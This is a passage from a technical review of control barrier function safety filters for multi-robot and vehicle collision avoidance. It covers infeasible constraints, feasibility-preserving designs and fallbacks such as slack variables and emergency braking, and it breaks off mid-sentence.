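Choi and colleagues illustrate the leaky corner with simulated air taxis, which have a minimum speed of 60 knots and turn at no more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second. For each pair, the researchers compute V, the greatest separation that the two aircraft can maintain if both do their best to avoid each other. The barrier function is V minus the required separation, and the pair is safe if this difference is at least zero. Each aircraft solves the same program for the pair and carries out its own part of the solution.

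Aircraft 1 flies east at 110 knots. Aircraft 2 is 1.3 kilometres ahead and slightly to the left, flying south-west across its path at the same speed. With only these two aircraft, the filters keep them apart and both reach their goals. A second scenario adds aircraft 3, also 1.3 kilometres ahead of aircraft 1 but 600 metres to the right, flying west at 60 knots. All three pairs start inside their safe sets and all three aircraft try to avoid collisions, but they still lose the required separation.

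The pairwise calculation for aircraft 1 and 2 assumes that aircraft 1 can use all its turning and braking ability to avoid aircraft 2, and the calculation for aircraft 1 and 3 assumes the same for aircraft 3. But when both are in front of it, aircraft 1 can turn only one way at a time, and turning right, away from aircraft 2, takes it towards aircraft 3.

A calculation for all three aircraft together would find the true safe set, but it would require much more computation. The relative state has five variables for two such aircraft and nine for three. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid grows from about 300 million points to 2 quadrillion. Choi and colleagues needed up to an hour on a graphics processor for the pairwise calculation.

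### At most one neighbour in the worst-case zone

Because the exact leaky corner is hard to compute, Choi and colleagues look for a smaller set that avoids it. They compute a second value, V_worst, for the case in which the neighbour makes the most harmful moves it can. If V_worst is below the required separation, the neighbour is in the worst-case zone of aircraft i, and aircraft i needs the neighbour's cooperation to stay safe.

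Their Proposition 1 requires that every neighbour form a safe pair with aircraft i, in the cooperative sense of V, and that at most one neighbour be in the worst-case zone. Under these conditions, aircraft i and its neighbours can take actions that keep every neighbour separated from aircraft i for all later time.

In the proof, aircraft i never has to respond to two neighbours at once. Aircraft i and the one neighbour in the zone carry out their pairwise manoeuvre, which may use all of aircraft i's manoeuvring capability. Every other neighbour keeps itself out of the zone, whatever aircraft i does.

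As defined, V_worst describes what aircraft i can guarantee against a hostile neighbour, while the proof requires the neighbour to have this guarantee against aircraft i. The two guarantees are the same if the aircraft are interchangeable, but they may differ if one aircraft is faster than the other.

A more serious limit, which Choi and colleagues state themselves, is that the proposition protects separation only from aircraft i. Two neighbours that both avoid aircraft i may still hit each other, and ruling this out would require analysing every combination of interactions, which they describe as an open problem. They also convert the zone into a simple distance and train the policy to avoid having more than one neighbour within it, rather than enforcing the proposition's conditions directly. For small drones with a required separation of half a metre, this distance is 1 metre. At run time,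 each vehicle's filter handles only its most urgent neighbour.

### Four drones and eight drones

Choi and colleagues compared their method, layered safety, with two others in simulation. One, DG-PPO, is a reinforcement learning method that learns a barrier function and a policy together, without a model of the drone. The other is a filter based on an exponential CBF, a type of high-order CBF. The researchers trained all three methods with four drones and tested them with four and with eight, for 25 episodes each. A near-collision is a recorded moment when two drones are less than half a metre apart.

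| Method | Near-collisions, 4 drones | Near-collisions, 8 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 0.04% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Exponential CBF filter | 0% | 8.8% | 93% |
| Layered safety | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The near-collision percentages, such as 9.1 percent, are shares of the recorded data rather than of episodes. Results for the exponential CBF filter varied greatly between episodes, with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points.

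Conflicting constraints could explain the jump from four drones to eight, because each drone then has seven possible conflicts to manage instead of three. But the layout also changed, from random starting positions to a line of drones that had to reach goals in a parallel line, in random order. The methods differ in other ways too. DG-PPO has to learn its barrier from experience, and Choi and colleagues note that exponential CBFs do not account for input limits, so some of that filter's failures may have come from limited braking rather than conflicts. The experiment supports the layered method as a whole more than it supports Proposition 1. Choi and colleagues write that their method "guarantees 100% safety" with more drones, but 25 episodes cannot establish this, and they list as a limitation that the formal guarantee covers only pairs.

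Other work also links infeasibility to the number of robots. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) warns that when a filter tuned on encounters between two vehicles is applied to larger groups, conflicts become more likely as the group grows. In simulations for *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026), Sah and Keshavan found that about half of all control steps were infeasible before they changed how the robots shared the work of avoidance.

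The way robots share responsibility for avoiding collisions can create a conflict. Suppose robot A is between robots B and C on a line, and each outer robot is closing in on A. Each pair needs a relative acceleration of 1 m/s² to stay safe. If each pair splits this equally, A must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² away from B and at 0.5 m/s² away from C. These are opposite directions, so A cannot do both, however strong its motors are. If B and C instead provide the full acceleration for their pairs, all three robots stay safe without A accelerating, provided that B and C can each accelerate at 1 m/s².

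Sah and Keshavan choose the shares that maximize the smallest margin among the robots. Infeasible steps fell to 6.2 percent, and runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. Many of the conflicts therefore came from the allocation, though better shares did not remove them all.

### Collisions in a moving crowd

Kim tested a filter with many simultaneous constraints in a simulated crowd. A velocity-controlled robot had to reach its goal among 10 to 20 moving obstacles, choosing a new action every 0.1 seconds. Kim trained two policies, one with an ordinary reward and one with an extra penalty for violating the barrier condition, and ran each with and without a CBF-QP for 500 episodes per setting. The results below are for 20 obstacles.

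| Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward with barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter cut the ordinary policy's collisions from 97 episodes to 54. With the filter on, adding the barrier penalty lowered collisions only to 49, a difference within the range of chance. The success and collision rates add up to 100 percent in every setting, so every robot that failed to arrive had collided.

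Moving obstacles can create conflicts even for a velocity-controlled robot. Suppose two people approach the robot from exactly opposite sides, each at speed w, and their gaps to the robot are p₁ and p₂. The robot must retreat from the first at w − αp₁ or faster, and from the second at w − αp₂ or faster. No velocity does both if

α(p₁ + p₂) < 2w

At a walking speed of 1 metre per second and a gain of 1, the program becomes infeasible when the two gaps add up to less than 2 metres. The robot may still have time to step sideways, but at that instant a sideways step changes neither distance, so it does not help satisfy the conditions. A higher gain delays this conflict. At α = 4, it occurs only when the gaps add up to less than half a metre. For vehicles with inertia, by contrast, a higher gain made infeasibility more likely.

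Kim lists incompatible constraints under limited actuation among several possible causes of the remaining collisions. Another is that the robot holds each action for a tenth of a second, while the theory assumes continuous updates. In that time, an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres. Model mismatch and the solver's numerical tolerances can add to the error. A single fast obstacle can also make the program infeasible, as the advancing wall did.

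Kim gives no infeasibility rate for the crowd trials, so the 10.8 percent cannot be divided among these causes. Logging the joint-feasibility margin and the margin for each obstacle alone would help to separate them. In a conflict, the joint margin is negative while every separate margin is positive or zero. If an obstacle is too fast, its own margin is negative as well. If the joint margin stays positive until contact, the cause lies in the timing, the model or the solver.

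## Designing a filter whose program always has a solution

A conflict between conditions or motor limits appears only when the machine reaches a state where no allowed action satisfies them all. A designer can keep the machine away from such states by making the filter act earlier. But the stricter filter must also always have a solution, and it may rule out states that are safe. The example of the vehicle in front of the wall, with brakes limited to 5 metres per second squared, shows how several designs handle both problems.

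### Adding a feasibility constraint

Let s be the vehicle's speed towards the wall. With two equal gains α, the high-order CBF requires braking of 2αs − α²p, so the program has a solution as long as

F = u_max − 2αs + α²p ≥ 0

An obvious remedy is to treat F as another barrier function. But its condition may conflict with the others, which would call for another constraint, and so on. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, note that this process has no guaranteed end. They instead choose the gain for F so that its condition repeats the original barrier condition plus one extra term. If that term is never negative, the original condition implies the new one. For the wall, keeping the term non-negative amounts to a speed limit:

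s ≤ 2u_max/α

When F reaches zero, the filter must brake fully. F then changes at the rate 2αu_max − α²s, which is nonnegative below the speed limit, so F cannot drop below zero. The speed limit cannot conflict with the barrier condition because full braking satisfies both.

With α = 2, the feasibility constraint limits speed to 5 metres per second. Guaranteeing a solution in the whole protected set would lower the limit to 2.5. The feasibility constraint allows the higher speed because it covers only vehicles that start where the program already has a solution.

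In the cruise-control example of Xiao and colleagues, the limit applies to the speed relative to the car ahead, which drives at 13.9 metres per second. The following car can brake at 3.9 metres per second squared and has a desired speed of 24 metres per second. With gains of 1 and 2, the constraint caps its speed at 19.8, so it can't reach the desired speed. Lowering the gains to 0.5 and 1 raises the cap to 25.7. In their simulations, some programs had no solution without the constraint, but all of them did with it.

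The constraint is sufficient but not necessary to keep the program feasible. For the wall with α = 3, it caps the speed at 3.3 metres per second, although a vehicle approaching from far away at a constant 4.5 metres per second would never make the program infeasible. The general theorem also needs an extra term whose condition permits zero action and points in the same direction in action space as the barrier condition, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a term may not exist for a given machine. With several safety constraints, the designer must also check that the added constraints do not conflict with one another.

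### Shrinking the safe set until the motors suffice

Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, build a chain of functions like that of the high-order CBF, but compute each link for the worst allowed action:

b₁(x) = min over u in U of [ḣ(x, u) + α₀(h(x))]

Here α₀ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. If b₁ is non-negative at a state on the boundary of the safe set, h cannot fall there whatever the controller does. The controller therefore only has to keep b₁ non-negative. If the motors cannot always do that either, the designer repeats the step with b₁ in place of h. The designer can stop once every state where all the functions are non-negative has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition for the last function. The filter then enforces only that condition.

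In Agrawal and Panagou's cruise-control example, the gap to the car ahead must be at least 1.8 seconds times the speed, and the car can brake at no more than a quarter of g. They used two extra links and ran a numerical optimizer to find the state with the smallest margin. That margin was 2.33, so they concluded that the design was valid. Such an optimizer can miss the true minimum, but with only two state variables it would be easy to check the result on a fine grid. In simulation, the filter started braking after 2.9 seconds and stayed safe. An earlier controller, designed without regard to the brake limit, started braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds and then left the safe set.

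Planning for the worst action can waste space. For the wall, with gains of 2 and one link more than the high-order CBF, the protected set is p ≥ s + 1.25 for speeds up to 5 metres per second. Even a parked vehicle has to be at least 1.25 metres from the wall, because full acceleration towards the wall from any closer would violate the previous link's condition, even though the filter would never choose that action. With the functions that Agrawal and Panagou chose for cruise control, 4h and 7√h, the distance at rest drops to 13 centimetres, but at 5 metres per second the vehicle needs 4.4 metres, compared with 2.5 for full braking.

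### Simulating a backup policy

A backup CBF replaces the search for a formula with a simulation. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking to a stop, and a small set S₀ in which that policy can keep the machine safe forever, such as the set of states at rest. Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the machine would reach from x after following the backup policy for τ seconds. In the tutorial by Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, the protected set contains every state x for which

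h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for all τ between 0 and T, and φ(T, x) is in S₀

At every step, the filter simulates the policy from the current state. It then solves a quadratic program with one barrier condition for each simulated moment and one for the final state.

The backup action always satisfies these conditions. If the machine follows the backup policy for an instant, it moves along the trajectory the filter has just simulated, so its predicted position at each future moment, and therefore the predicted value of h, does not change. A rate of change of zero satisfies the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0. The condition on the final state holds because the policy keeps the machine in S₀, if the designer chooses a suitable gain. The program can select any other action that meets the conditions and is closer to the nominal one.

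The argument also covers several fixed obstacles, because the filter checks a single trajectory against all of them. For two walls that meet in a corner, the protected set automatically excludes states from which braking would avoid either wall alone but not both.

For the single wall, Chen and colleagues show that using full braking as the backup policy gives exactly the braking-distance barrier, p − s²/(2u_max), and so recovers the whole viability kernel. The table compares the highest speed towards the wall, in metres per second, that different designs permit.

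| Distance to wall (m) | Backup: full braking | Backup: half braking | Feasibility constraint, α = 2 | High-order CBF, α = 1, top speed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A backup policy that uses only half the available braking force lowers the permitted speed by 29 percent at every distance. The columns for backup policies also assume that the simulation is long enough for the vehicle to stop. With T = 1 second, full braking can reduce the speed by only 5 metres per second, so a vehicle moving faster than that would be outside the protected set even on an empty road.

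Braking may also be the wrong manoeuvre. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, but only has to move 1 metre sideways to clear an obstacle. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, the swerve takes 0.63 seconds, during which the car travels 6.3 metres forward. Between 6.3 and 10 metres from the obstacle, a filter with a braking backup classifies the car as unsafe although it can still swerve. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related drawback. Because the filter uses the backup manoeuvre to assess safety, it may change a nominal action even when the nominal controller would have stayed safe by itself.

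Chen and colleagues compared plots of protected sets for a lane-keeping car but gave no volumes. The set from their first backup policy was clearly smaller than the one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. With a more aggressive policy that also stopped the car, the two sets were almost identical. Later methods are meant to make the choice of policy less critical. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, compute a larger S₀ together with a matching controller, and *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the protected sets of several backup policies.

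The simulation requires no advance computation over the whole state space, so backup CBFs can handle systems with more state variables than reachability can. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, each step took about 33 milliseconds, most of it spent solving a program with many constraints.

### Turning motor limits into state constraints

Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*, object that a backup CBF needs a separate barrier condition for each simulated moment, and that these conditions may have no common solution. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that this cannot happen inside the protected set, because the backup action satisfies all the conditions there. It can happen once a disturbance or an inaccurate model has left the machine outside that set, because some predicted value of h is then negative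 and has to rise, but the backup action only keeps it constant.

Their alternative, first set out by Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, needs no simulation. In its simplest form, the filter computes w, the rate of change of the motor command u, so u̇ = w. The command becomes part of the state, and its limits, −5 ≤ u ≤ 5, become two more barrier functions, 5 − u and 5 + u. The new input w has no limits.

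To avoid conflicts between the barrier functions, the method merges them into one with a soft minimum:

−(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρb₁) + … + e^(−ρb_N))

This function is smooth and lies below the smallest bᵢ by at most log(N)/ρ. With nine functions and ρ = 10, as in a simulation of a wheeled robot among obstacles, the gap is at most 0.22. A larger ρ excludes less of the safe space but makes the merged function turn more sharply where two constraints meet. The program then has only one condition, and the 2024 version solves the program with a formula.

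The guarantee still assumes that at every point on the boundary of the merged set, either w can raise the merged function or the function is already rising. For the wall, this assumption can fail where the safety constraint calls for more braking than the brake limit allows. At such a point, the effects of w through the safety constraint and the brake limit cancel, so w cannot change the merged function. If ρ is large, the function rises there only if s is below 2u_max/α, the same speed limit that the feasibility constraint imposed. The designer therefore still has to account for weak brakes when checking the boundary assumption.

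### Reachability and predictive filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability produces a value function that is non-negative exactly on the viability kernel. If a filter uses this function as its barrier and the gain is large enough, its program always has a solution in the kernel under mild smoothness conditions. The design gives up no safe states apart from numerical error. For a car with three state variables, Chen and colleagues computed the function in 37 seconds, and each program then took half a millisecond to solve. They put the practical limit at four or five state variables.

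A predictive safety filter avoids computing the kernel by planning a whole sequence of actions. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for linear models, which is again a quadratic program:

minimize ‖u_nom − u₀‖² subject to the model, the state and motor limits at steps 0 to N, and x_N in X_f

The terminal set X_f serves as S₀, a region where the machine can remain safely forever. The filter executes only the first action, u₀, and plans again at the next step.

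A program of this kind is recursively feasible, meaning that a solution now guarantees one at the next step. The next plan can be made by dropping the first action from the current plan and adding at the end an action that keeps the machine in X_f. This shifted plan satisfies the new program if the machine has moved as the model predicted and the constraints have not changed. The optimizer chooses the manoeuvre, so the designer does not have to guess a good policy as they would with a backup CBF. However, the program has N times as many action variables, and a short plan restricts speed just as a short simulation does. If the plan must end at rest within half a second, the vehicle can't exceed 2.5 metres per second.

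Yin and colleagues train the constraints of such a program by reinforcement learning instead of deriving them from a model. They then check the result by searching for a safe state and a nominal action for which the filter's solution leads out of the safe set. Unlike the filter, this check requires a model, and it covers only linear dynamics. It also assumes that the learned program has a solution. The search would skip any state where the program has none, so the certificate covers unsafe solutions but does not by itself rule out infeasibility.

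### Exact tests for linear models

For a linear machine with flat safety boundaries, such as upper and lower limits on speed or position, each barrier condition has the same direction in action space at every state, and only the required amount changes. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) groups conditions that point along the same line. Each group sets lower and upper bounds on a single number, and the program has a solution if, in every group, the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound. Motor limits add more bounds. This form of the test requires the groups' directions to be independent and the motors to be able to set each number separately.

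These inequalities describe exactly where the filter's program has a solution, and a linear program can check whether that region contains the whole protected set. The linear program can also compute the final gain, which is applied in the last link of the chain. Raising the final gain alone never causes infeasibility within the protected set. In the earlier wall examples, higher gains caused infeasibility because both gains rose together, which added faster states to the set.

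Some conflicts remain whatever the final gain is. With both gains at 2, the wall vehicle had to brake at 10 metres per second squared when it was 2.5 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second. The final gain has no effect at that state because it multiplies ψ₁, which is zero there, so the designer has to lower the first gain or the top speed. Mousavi and colleagues had to lower the first gain in an example with five constraints and an acceleration limit of 2, because one state in the protected set required an acceleration of 2.6. They halved the first gain of two constraints, which removed such states, and then showed that any common final gain of at least 7/19 was enough for the program to always have a solution.

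They also give an exact test for a single barrier around an elliptical obstacle, for a machine with unlimited inputs. Its result does not depend on the gain. They warn that even if several such barriers each pass this test, the barriers may not be jointly feasible.

Mousavi and colleagues tested their filter in a nonlinear aircraft simulation, where it used two control inputs to keep roll rate, sideslip and sideways load within limits. Sideways load peaked at 0.0077 g against a limit of 0.008 g, while a filter that did not enforce this limit let it reach 0.0098 g. They count this as empirical evidence only, because their certificate covers a linear model in continuous time.

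### New obstacles, other vehicles and sampled control

All of these guarantees assume an accurate model, a start inside the protected set and constraints known in advance. When a sensor detects a new obstacle, the constraints change, and the vehicle may already be outside the new protected set. At 5 metres per second, a vehicle that detects a wall 3 metres ahead can still stop, so a backup CBF with full braking still has a solution. The filter with the feasibility constraint and α = 2 needs 3.75 metres at that speed. At 3 metres, its barrier condition requires braking at 8 metres per second squared, so its program is infeasible. One precaution is to treat the edge of the sensor's view as a wall, which makes the vehicle slow down whenever the visible distance is too short for its speed.

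With many agents, the model usually fails first, because the other agents' motion depends on decisions that the filter can only predict. Two vehicles approaching head-on at 5 metres per second each can stop within a gap of 5 metres if both brake fully, but they need 7.5 metres if one uses only half its braking force. Chen and colleagues tested their method on two aeroplanes, assuming that the other plane kept its heading, and they say that backup CBFs handle malicious disturbances poorly. Simulating a cooperating team jointly can restore the guarantee if every vehicle follows the backup policy used to predict its motion.

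Sampled control breaks the assumption that the filter can react continuously. Xiao and colleagues also tested the braking-distance barrier in their cruise-control simulation, and the program became infeasible, even though full braking satisfies the barrier condition whenever the barrier is non-negative. Their 0.1-second control interval is a likely cause. When the two cars drive at the same speed, the barrier's rate of change does not depend on the action, so the filter may allow full acceleration for the whole interval. By the end of it, the car is 0.39 metres per second faster than the one ahead and has lost 4 centimetres of margin. If the margin was smaller than that to begin with, the barrier is now negative and the condition requires it to rise, but full braking does little more than hold it constant.

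Backup CBFs have a second sampling problem, because a computer can check the simulated trajectory only at selected moments. *SafeSpace* notes that this makes the protected set slightly too large. At 5 metres per second with a check every 0.1 seconds, the simulated vehicle moves half a metre between checks, so it could pass through a thin post undetected. Chen and colleagues note that a bound on how fast the trajectory can change also bounds this error, so the designer can add a matching safety margin around every obstacle.

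## What is executed when the program has no solution

Even a filter that is feasible by design can end up without a solution, for instance after a gust of wind. The solver then returns no usable action, but the motors still need a command. The fallback is whatever command the surrounding software sends them. A simulation can end the run instead, as the *safe_control* library does, but a real vehicle keeps moving.

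For the vehicle in front of the wall, with both gains at 3 and brakes limited to 5 metres per second squared, the program became infeasible 2.35 metres from the wall, at a speed of 4.36 metres per second. The table shows how much the outcome depends on what is executed next, assuming that the nominal action is still zero acceleration, which would keep the speed constant. The rows for slack assume that the filter relaxes its constraint only while the original program has no solution.

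| Fallback | What determines the action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking to a standstill | The backup policy | Stops 45 cm from the wall |
| Slack with a penalty of 10,000 | The filter, almost entirely | Brakes fully for 0.41 s, then approaches the wall without touching it |
| Slack with a penalty of 1 | The filter and the policy, in equal parts | Hits the wall at 0.95 m/s |
| Last feasible action | An earlier solution of the program | Stops or crashes, depending on timing |
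| Most urgent constraint only | The filter | No help, since the only constraint is the one that failed |
| Pass-through | The policy | Hits the wall at 4.36 m/s |

### Braking and learned backup policies

Full braking works here because the vehicle is still inside the viability kernel, so the guarantee depends on where the program fails. At a gain of 4, the program fails at 2.06 metres, where full braking can only reduce the impact speed to about 1.4 metres per second. A backup CBF rules out such late failures if its model is right, but a braking routine added to an ordinary CBF-QP does not.

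The designer also has to decide when the fallback ends. Under full braking, the required deceleration first rises to almost 6 metres per second squared and then falls, so the program has a solution again after 0.41 seconds. If the filter resumes at that point, it brakes less hard and the vehicle creeps towards the wall. If the fallback continues to a standstill, it lasts 0.87 seconds. The policy's output does not affect the motion during the fallback.

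Some machines cannot brake, and others become harder to steer when they do. Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, a paper on uncrewed boats, that many vehicles turn poorly at low thrust. A boat that cuts its engines to avoid a collision may therefore lose the ability to steer out of the way.

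If a machine has no obvious emergency manoeuvre, engineers can train one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, do this for four-legged robots playing a touchdown game, in which a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for an action close to the proposed one and certified by a learned safety critic. If it finds none, the robot switches to a fallback policy trained against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. In simulated games between two identical robots, 90 percent of episodes were free of violations. The other 10 percent may include failures of the fallback as well as unsafe actions that the critic wrongly certified.

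Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a similar fallback for a robot arm that must obey instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In two of their tasks, picking up a block and wiping a table, the filter generates 100 random variations of the nominal action and executes the closest one that its critic accepts. If the critic rejects all of them, the arm executes the average action of a policy trained only for safety. The arm may resort to this policy even when a safe action exists, because all 100 samples around a bad nominal action may miss it.

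Tabbara and colleagues also tested using the safety policy to respond to every rejected action, which shows how well the fallback works by itself. When the filter had the exact positions of the objects, the arm still hit a forbidden object in 60 percent of block-picking episodes and 38 percent of wiping episodes, compared with 76 and 84 percent without a filter. A learned fallback can thus prevent many collisions, but it does not offer the kind of guarantee that full braking gives inside the viability kernel.

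### Slack variables

A slack variable keeps the program solvable by allowing it to violate a constraint at a price. Let d be the braking that the barrier condition requires. If the filter penalizes the square of the shortfall with weight λ, it minimizes

(u − u_nom)² + λ(d − u)²

When d is more than the nominal braking and the result is within the motor limits, the solution is

u = (u_nom + λd)/(1 + λ)

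This is a weighted average of the policy's proposal and the required braking, d. For a nominal action of zero, the average is λd/(1 + λ). With d = 5 metres per second squared, a penalty of 99 gives 4.95, a penalty of 9 gives 4.5 and a penalty of 1 gives 2.5. A weaker penalty gives the policy's proposal more influence. If the policy accelerates towards the wall at 5 metres per second squared, a penalty of 9 leaves 4 metres per second squared of braking and a penalty of 1 leaves none. The software should limit the nominal action to the motor's range before averaging, since otherwise a policy could outweigh the penalty by proposing a very large acceleration.

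If the slack variable is always in the program, it weakens the filter even when the original constraint can be met. At a gain of 2, the original program stays feasible throughout for the vehicle that cruises towards the wall at 5 metres per second. With a permanent slack variable and a penalty of 1, the vehicle always brakes half as hard as required and hits the wall at about 1 metre per second, because it now moves like an underdamped spring, which overshoots its resting point. With a penalty of 9, it still touches the wall, but at only 3 millimetres per second.

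One remedy is to solve the original program first and add slack only if that fails. Another is to penalize the shortfall instead of its square. The penalty per unit of violation then stays constant as the violation shrinks, and above a certain weight the filter uses slack only when the motors cannot meet the constraint. In the wall example, a weight of 20 is enough for any nominal action between −5 and 5.

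A strong penalty makes the vehicle brake as hard as it can, but no penalty can remove the slack that comes from limited brakes. At one point during full braking, the constraint requires a deceleration of 5.96 m/s² and the brakes deliver 5, so the shortfall is 0.96 m/s² whether the penalty weight λ is a hundred or a billion.

The strength of a penalty also depends on how the designer writes h. For a barrier condition a · u ≥ b, the same calculation shows that a penalty of λ leaves 1/(1 + λ‖a‖²) of the original violation, if the motor limits do not interfere. If h is distance in metres and the action is velocity, ‖a‖ is 1 and a penalty of 1 leaves half the violation. If h is squared distance, ‖a‖ is 30 at 15 metres, and the same penalty leaves about a thousandth. Copying a penalty from one filter to another can therefore change how much control the policy has.

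### How recent filters use slack

Paine and colleagues explain that the program for their fleet may become infeasible because boats are too close together when the filter is switched on, or because wind and currents that the model omits push them together. Their filter adds slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible and penalizes that slack heavily, so that the boat makes what they call a "best effort" to return to a safe distance.

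In 100,000 simulated encounters, boats crossed a circle from different sides, and each filter was meant to keep them 15 metres apart. With the filter alone, there were no collisions, defined as a separation of less than 3 metres, but in 174 encounters the boats came within 10 metres of each other. The barrier condition therefore failed to hold the required distance in at least those encounters, though the safety radius was wide enough for the boats to violate it without colliding. Adding behaviours based on the maritime rules of the road reduced the near misses to 13 and the average extra distance travelled from 25 to 5.4 percent.

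Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, added a slack variable to the safety filter of a mobile robot that had to avoid pedestrians. In 10 trials, one or two people deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it avoided them every time. In one trial they describe in detail, the barrier value became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed. They argue that infeasibility did not cause this, because the slack variable kept the program feasible at all times, and attribute it instead to tyre slip, actuator dynamics and delayed perception.

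Derajić and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their argument does not establish it. A program with slack has a solution at every state, including those where the original constraint has none. Comparing the size of the slack with what the motors could still deliver would show whether the robot had run out of control authority. This question matters less for the outcome of these trials, because the researchers had trained the barrier with the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger than they really were.

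A filter can also be unsafe when its slack is small. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns a barrier function from recorded trajectories and uses the squared penalty described above. The paper reports that the slack stayed close to zero throughout its experiments, and attributes this to a barrier that takes the motor limits into account. Yet in a simulated task where a car had to steer around an obstacle, 1.7 percent of episodes were unsafe. The slack measures violations of the learned barrier condition, which the filter evaluates with a learned model of the car. If the barrier or the model is wrong, the filter can satisfy its constraint and still let the car crash. With the true model in the filter, the unsafe share fell to 0.5 percent.

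Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use slack while training teams of robots that will later operate without a filter. They keep the constraints hard for velocity-controlled robots, which can always stop. Robots with inertia can leave the protected set, for example by coasting towards an obstacle, so their filter has slack with a penalty of 10,000. Gadipudi and colleagues claim no safety guarantee for this training, although they recorded no collisions in any training run.

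The paper bounds each violation by the constraint's multiplier divided by the penalty. The multiplier measures how strongly the constraint affects the solution. The paper concludes that the violation is small at a penalty of 10,000, which is true where the motors can meet the constraint. Where they can't, the multiplier grows in proportion to the penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't reduce the violation.

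To teach the policy what to do near a collision, Gadipudi and colleagues place simulated robots in dangerous states and train the policy to imitate the filter's answers. For some of these robots the program has no solution, because they are approaching an obstacle too fast for any allowed acceleration to stop them. The filter then returns a best effort instead of a safe action, and the policy learns from that. When they checked the trained policies at the artificial states, the typical violation was between 1.15 and 1.25 metres per second squared for every policy trained this way, however well it imitated the filter. They attribute this to the filter's answers, which violate the constraints themselves.

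### Enforcing only the most urgent constraint

When several constraints conflict, the filter can drop all but one. The program then has a solution if the motors can meet the remaining constraint, but the safety guarantee covers only that constraint.

In the corner described earlier, the vehicle was a quarter of a metre from the tip, moving at 1 metre per second. If the filter enforces only the condition for the left wall, the vehicle brakes and accelerates to the right. It avoids the left wall but reaches the right one after a quarter of a second, moving towards its surface at 0.71 metres per second. With equal, strong slack penalties on both conditions, it brakes in a straight line and meets each wall at 0.5 metres per second. If the filter instead picks the more urgent wall at every step, it may switch back and forth, so the swerves cancel out and the vehicle again brakes roughly straight.

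Choi and colleagues' drones use this rule by design. Tabbara and colleagues tested it as an alternative to their main filter, with a separate filter for each object. When several filters reject an action at once, the arm follows the one with the lowest safety value. For wiping with exact object positions, separate filters led to collisions in 18 percent of episodes, compared with 48 percent for a single filter trained on all constraints. For picking up a block with camera images, separate filters did worse, with collisions in 56 percent of episodes compared with 46 percent. These differences cannot be attributed to the rule alone, because it only matters in episodes with more than one forbidden object, and the filters also differed in their training.

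In videos of failed episodes, when two forbidden objects were close together, the safety policy sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

### Repeating the last feasible action

A simple implementation may keep sending the last action the solver found. If the filter updates continuously, this is as good as full braking for the vehicle at the wall, because the vehicle was already braking at almost 5 metres per second squared when the program failed. But a real filter updates at intervals, so its last solution may be out of date.

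With a control interval of 0.1 seconds and a gain of 3, the outcome depends on where the vehicle is at each update. If one update occurs 3.33 metres from the wall, the next solution is to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, and the program after that is infeasible. Holding that braking rate stops the vehicle 6 centimetres from the wall. If the updates occur 7 centimetres earlier, the last solution is to brake at only 3.9 metres per second squared, and holding that rate lets the vehicle hit the wall at 1.5 metres per second. In both cases, full braking from the moment the program became infeasible would have stopped the vehicle about 29 centimetres from the wall.

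A repeated action also needs a stopping condition. If the motors can drive the vehicle backwards, holding the same braking acceleration after it has stopped makes it reverse towards whatever is behind it.

The same fallback can take effect when a solution exists but arrives late. The sampling filter of Tabbara and colleagues takes about 220 milliseconds per step, while their arm needs a command every 50 milliseconds. Their simulator waits for the result, but a physical arm would have to do something in the meantime. If its controller held the previous command, that command would run for more than four intervals. Sending the safety policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds, which fits within one interval.

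### Choosing the least harmful action

*FAITH* replaces the solver with a neural network that maps the state and the nominal action to an executed action. Its training also determines what happens in infeasible states, so there is no separate fallback. A critic predicts Q, the lowest peak harm that the robot can still achieve after taking a given action. Harm above zero means a violation. The network learns to minimize

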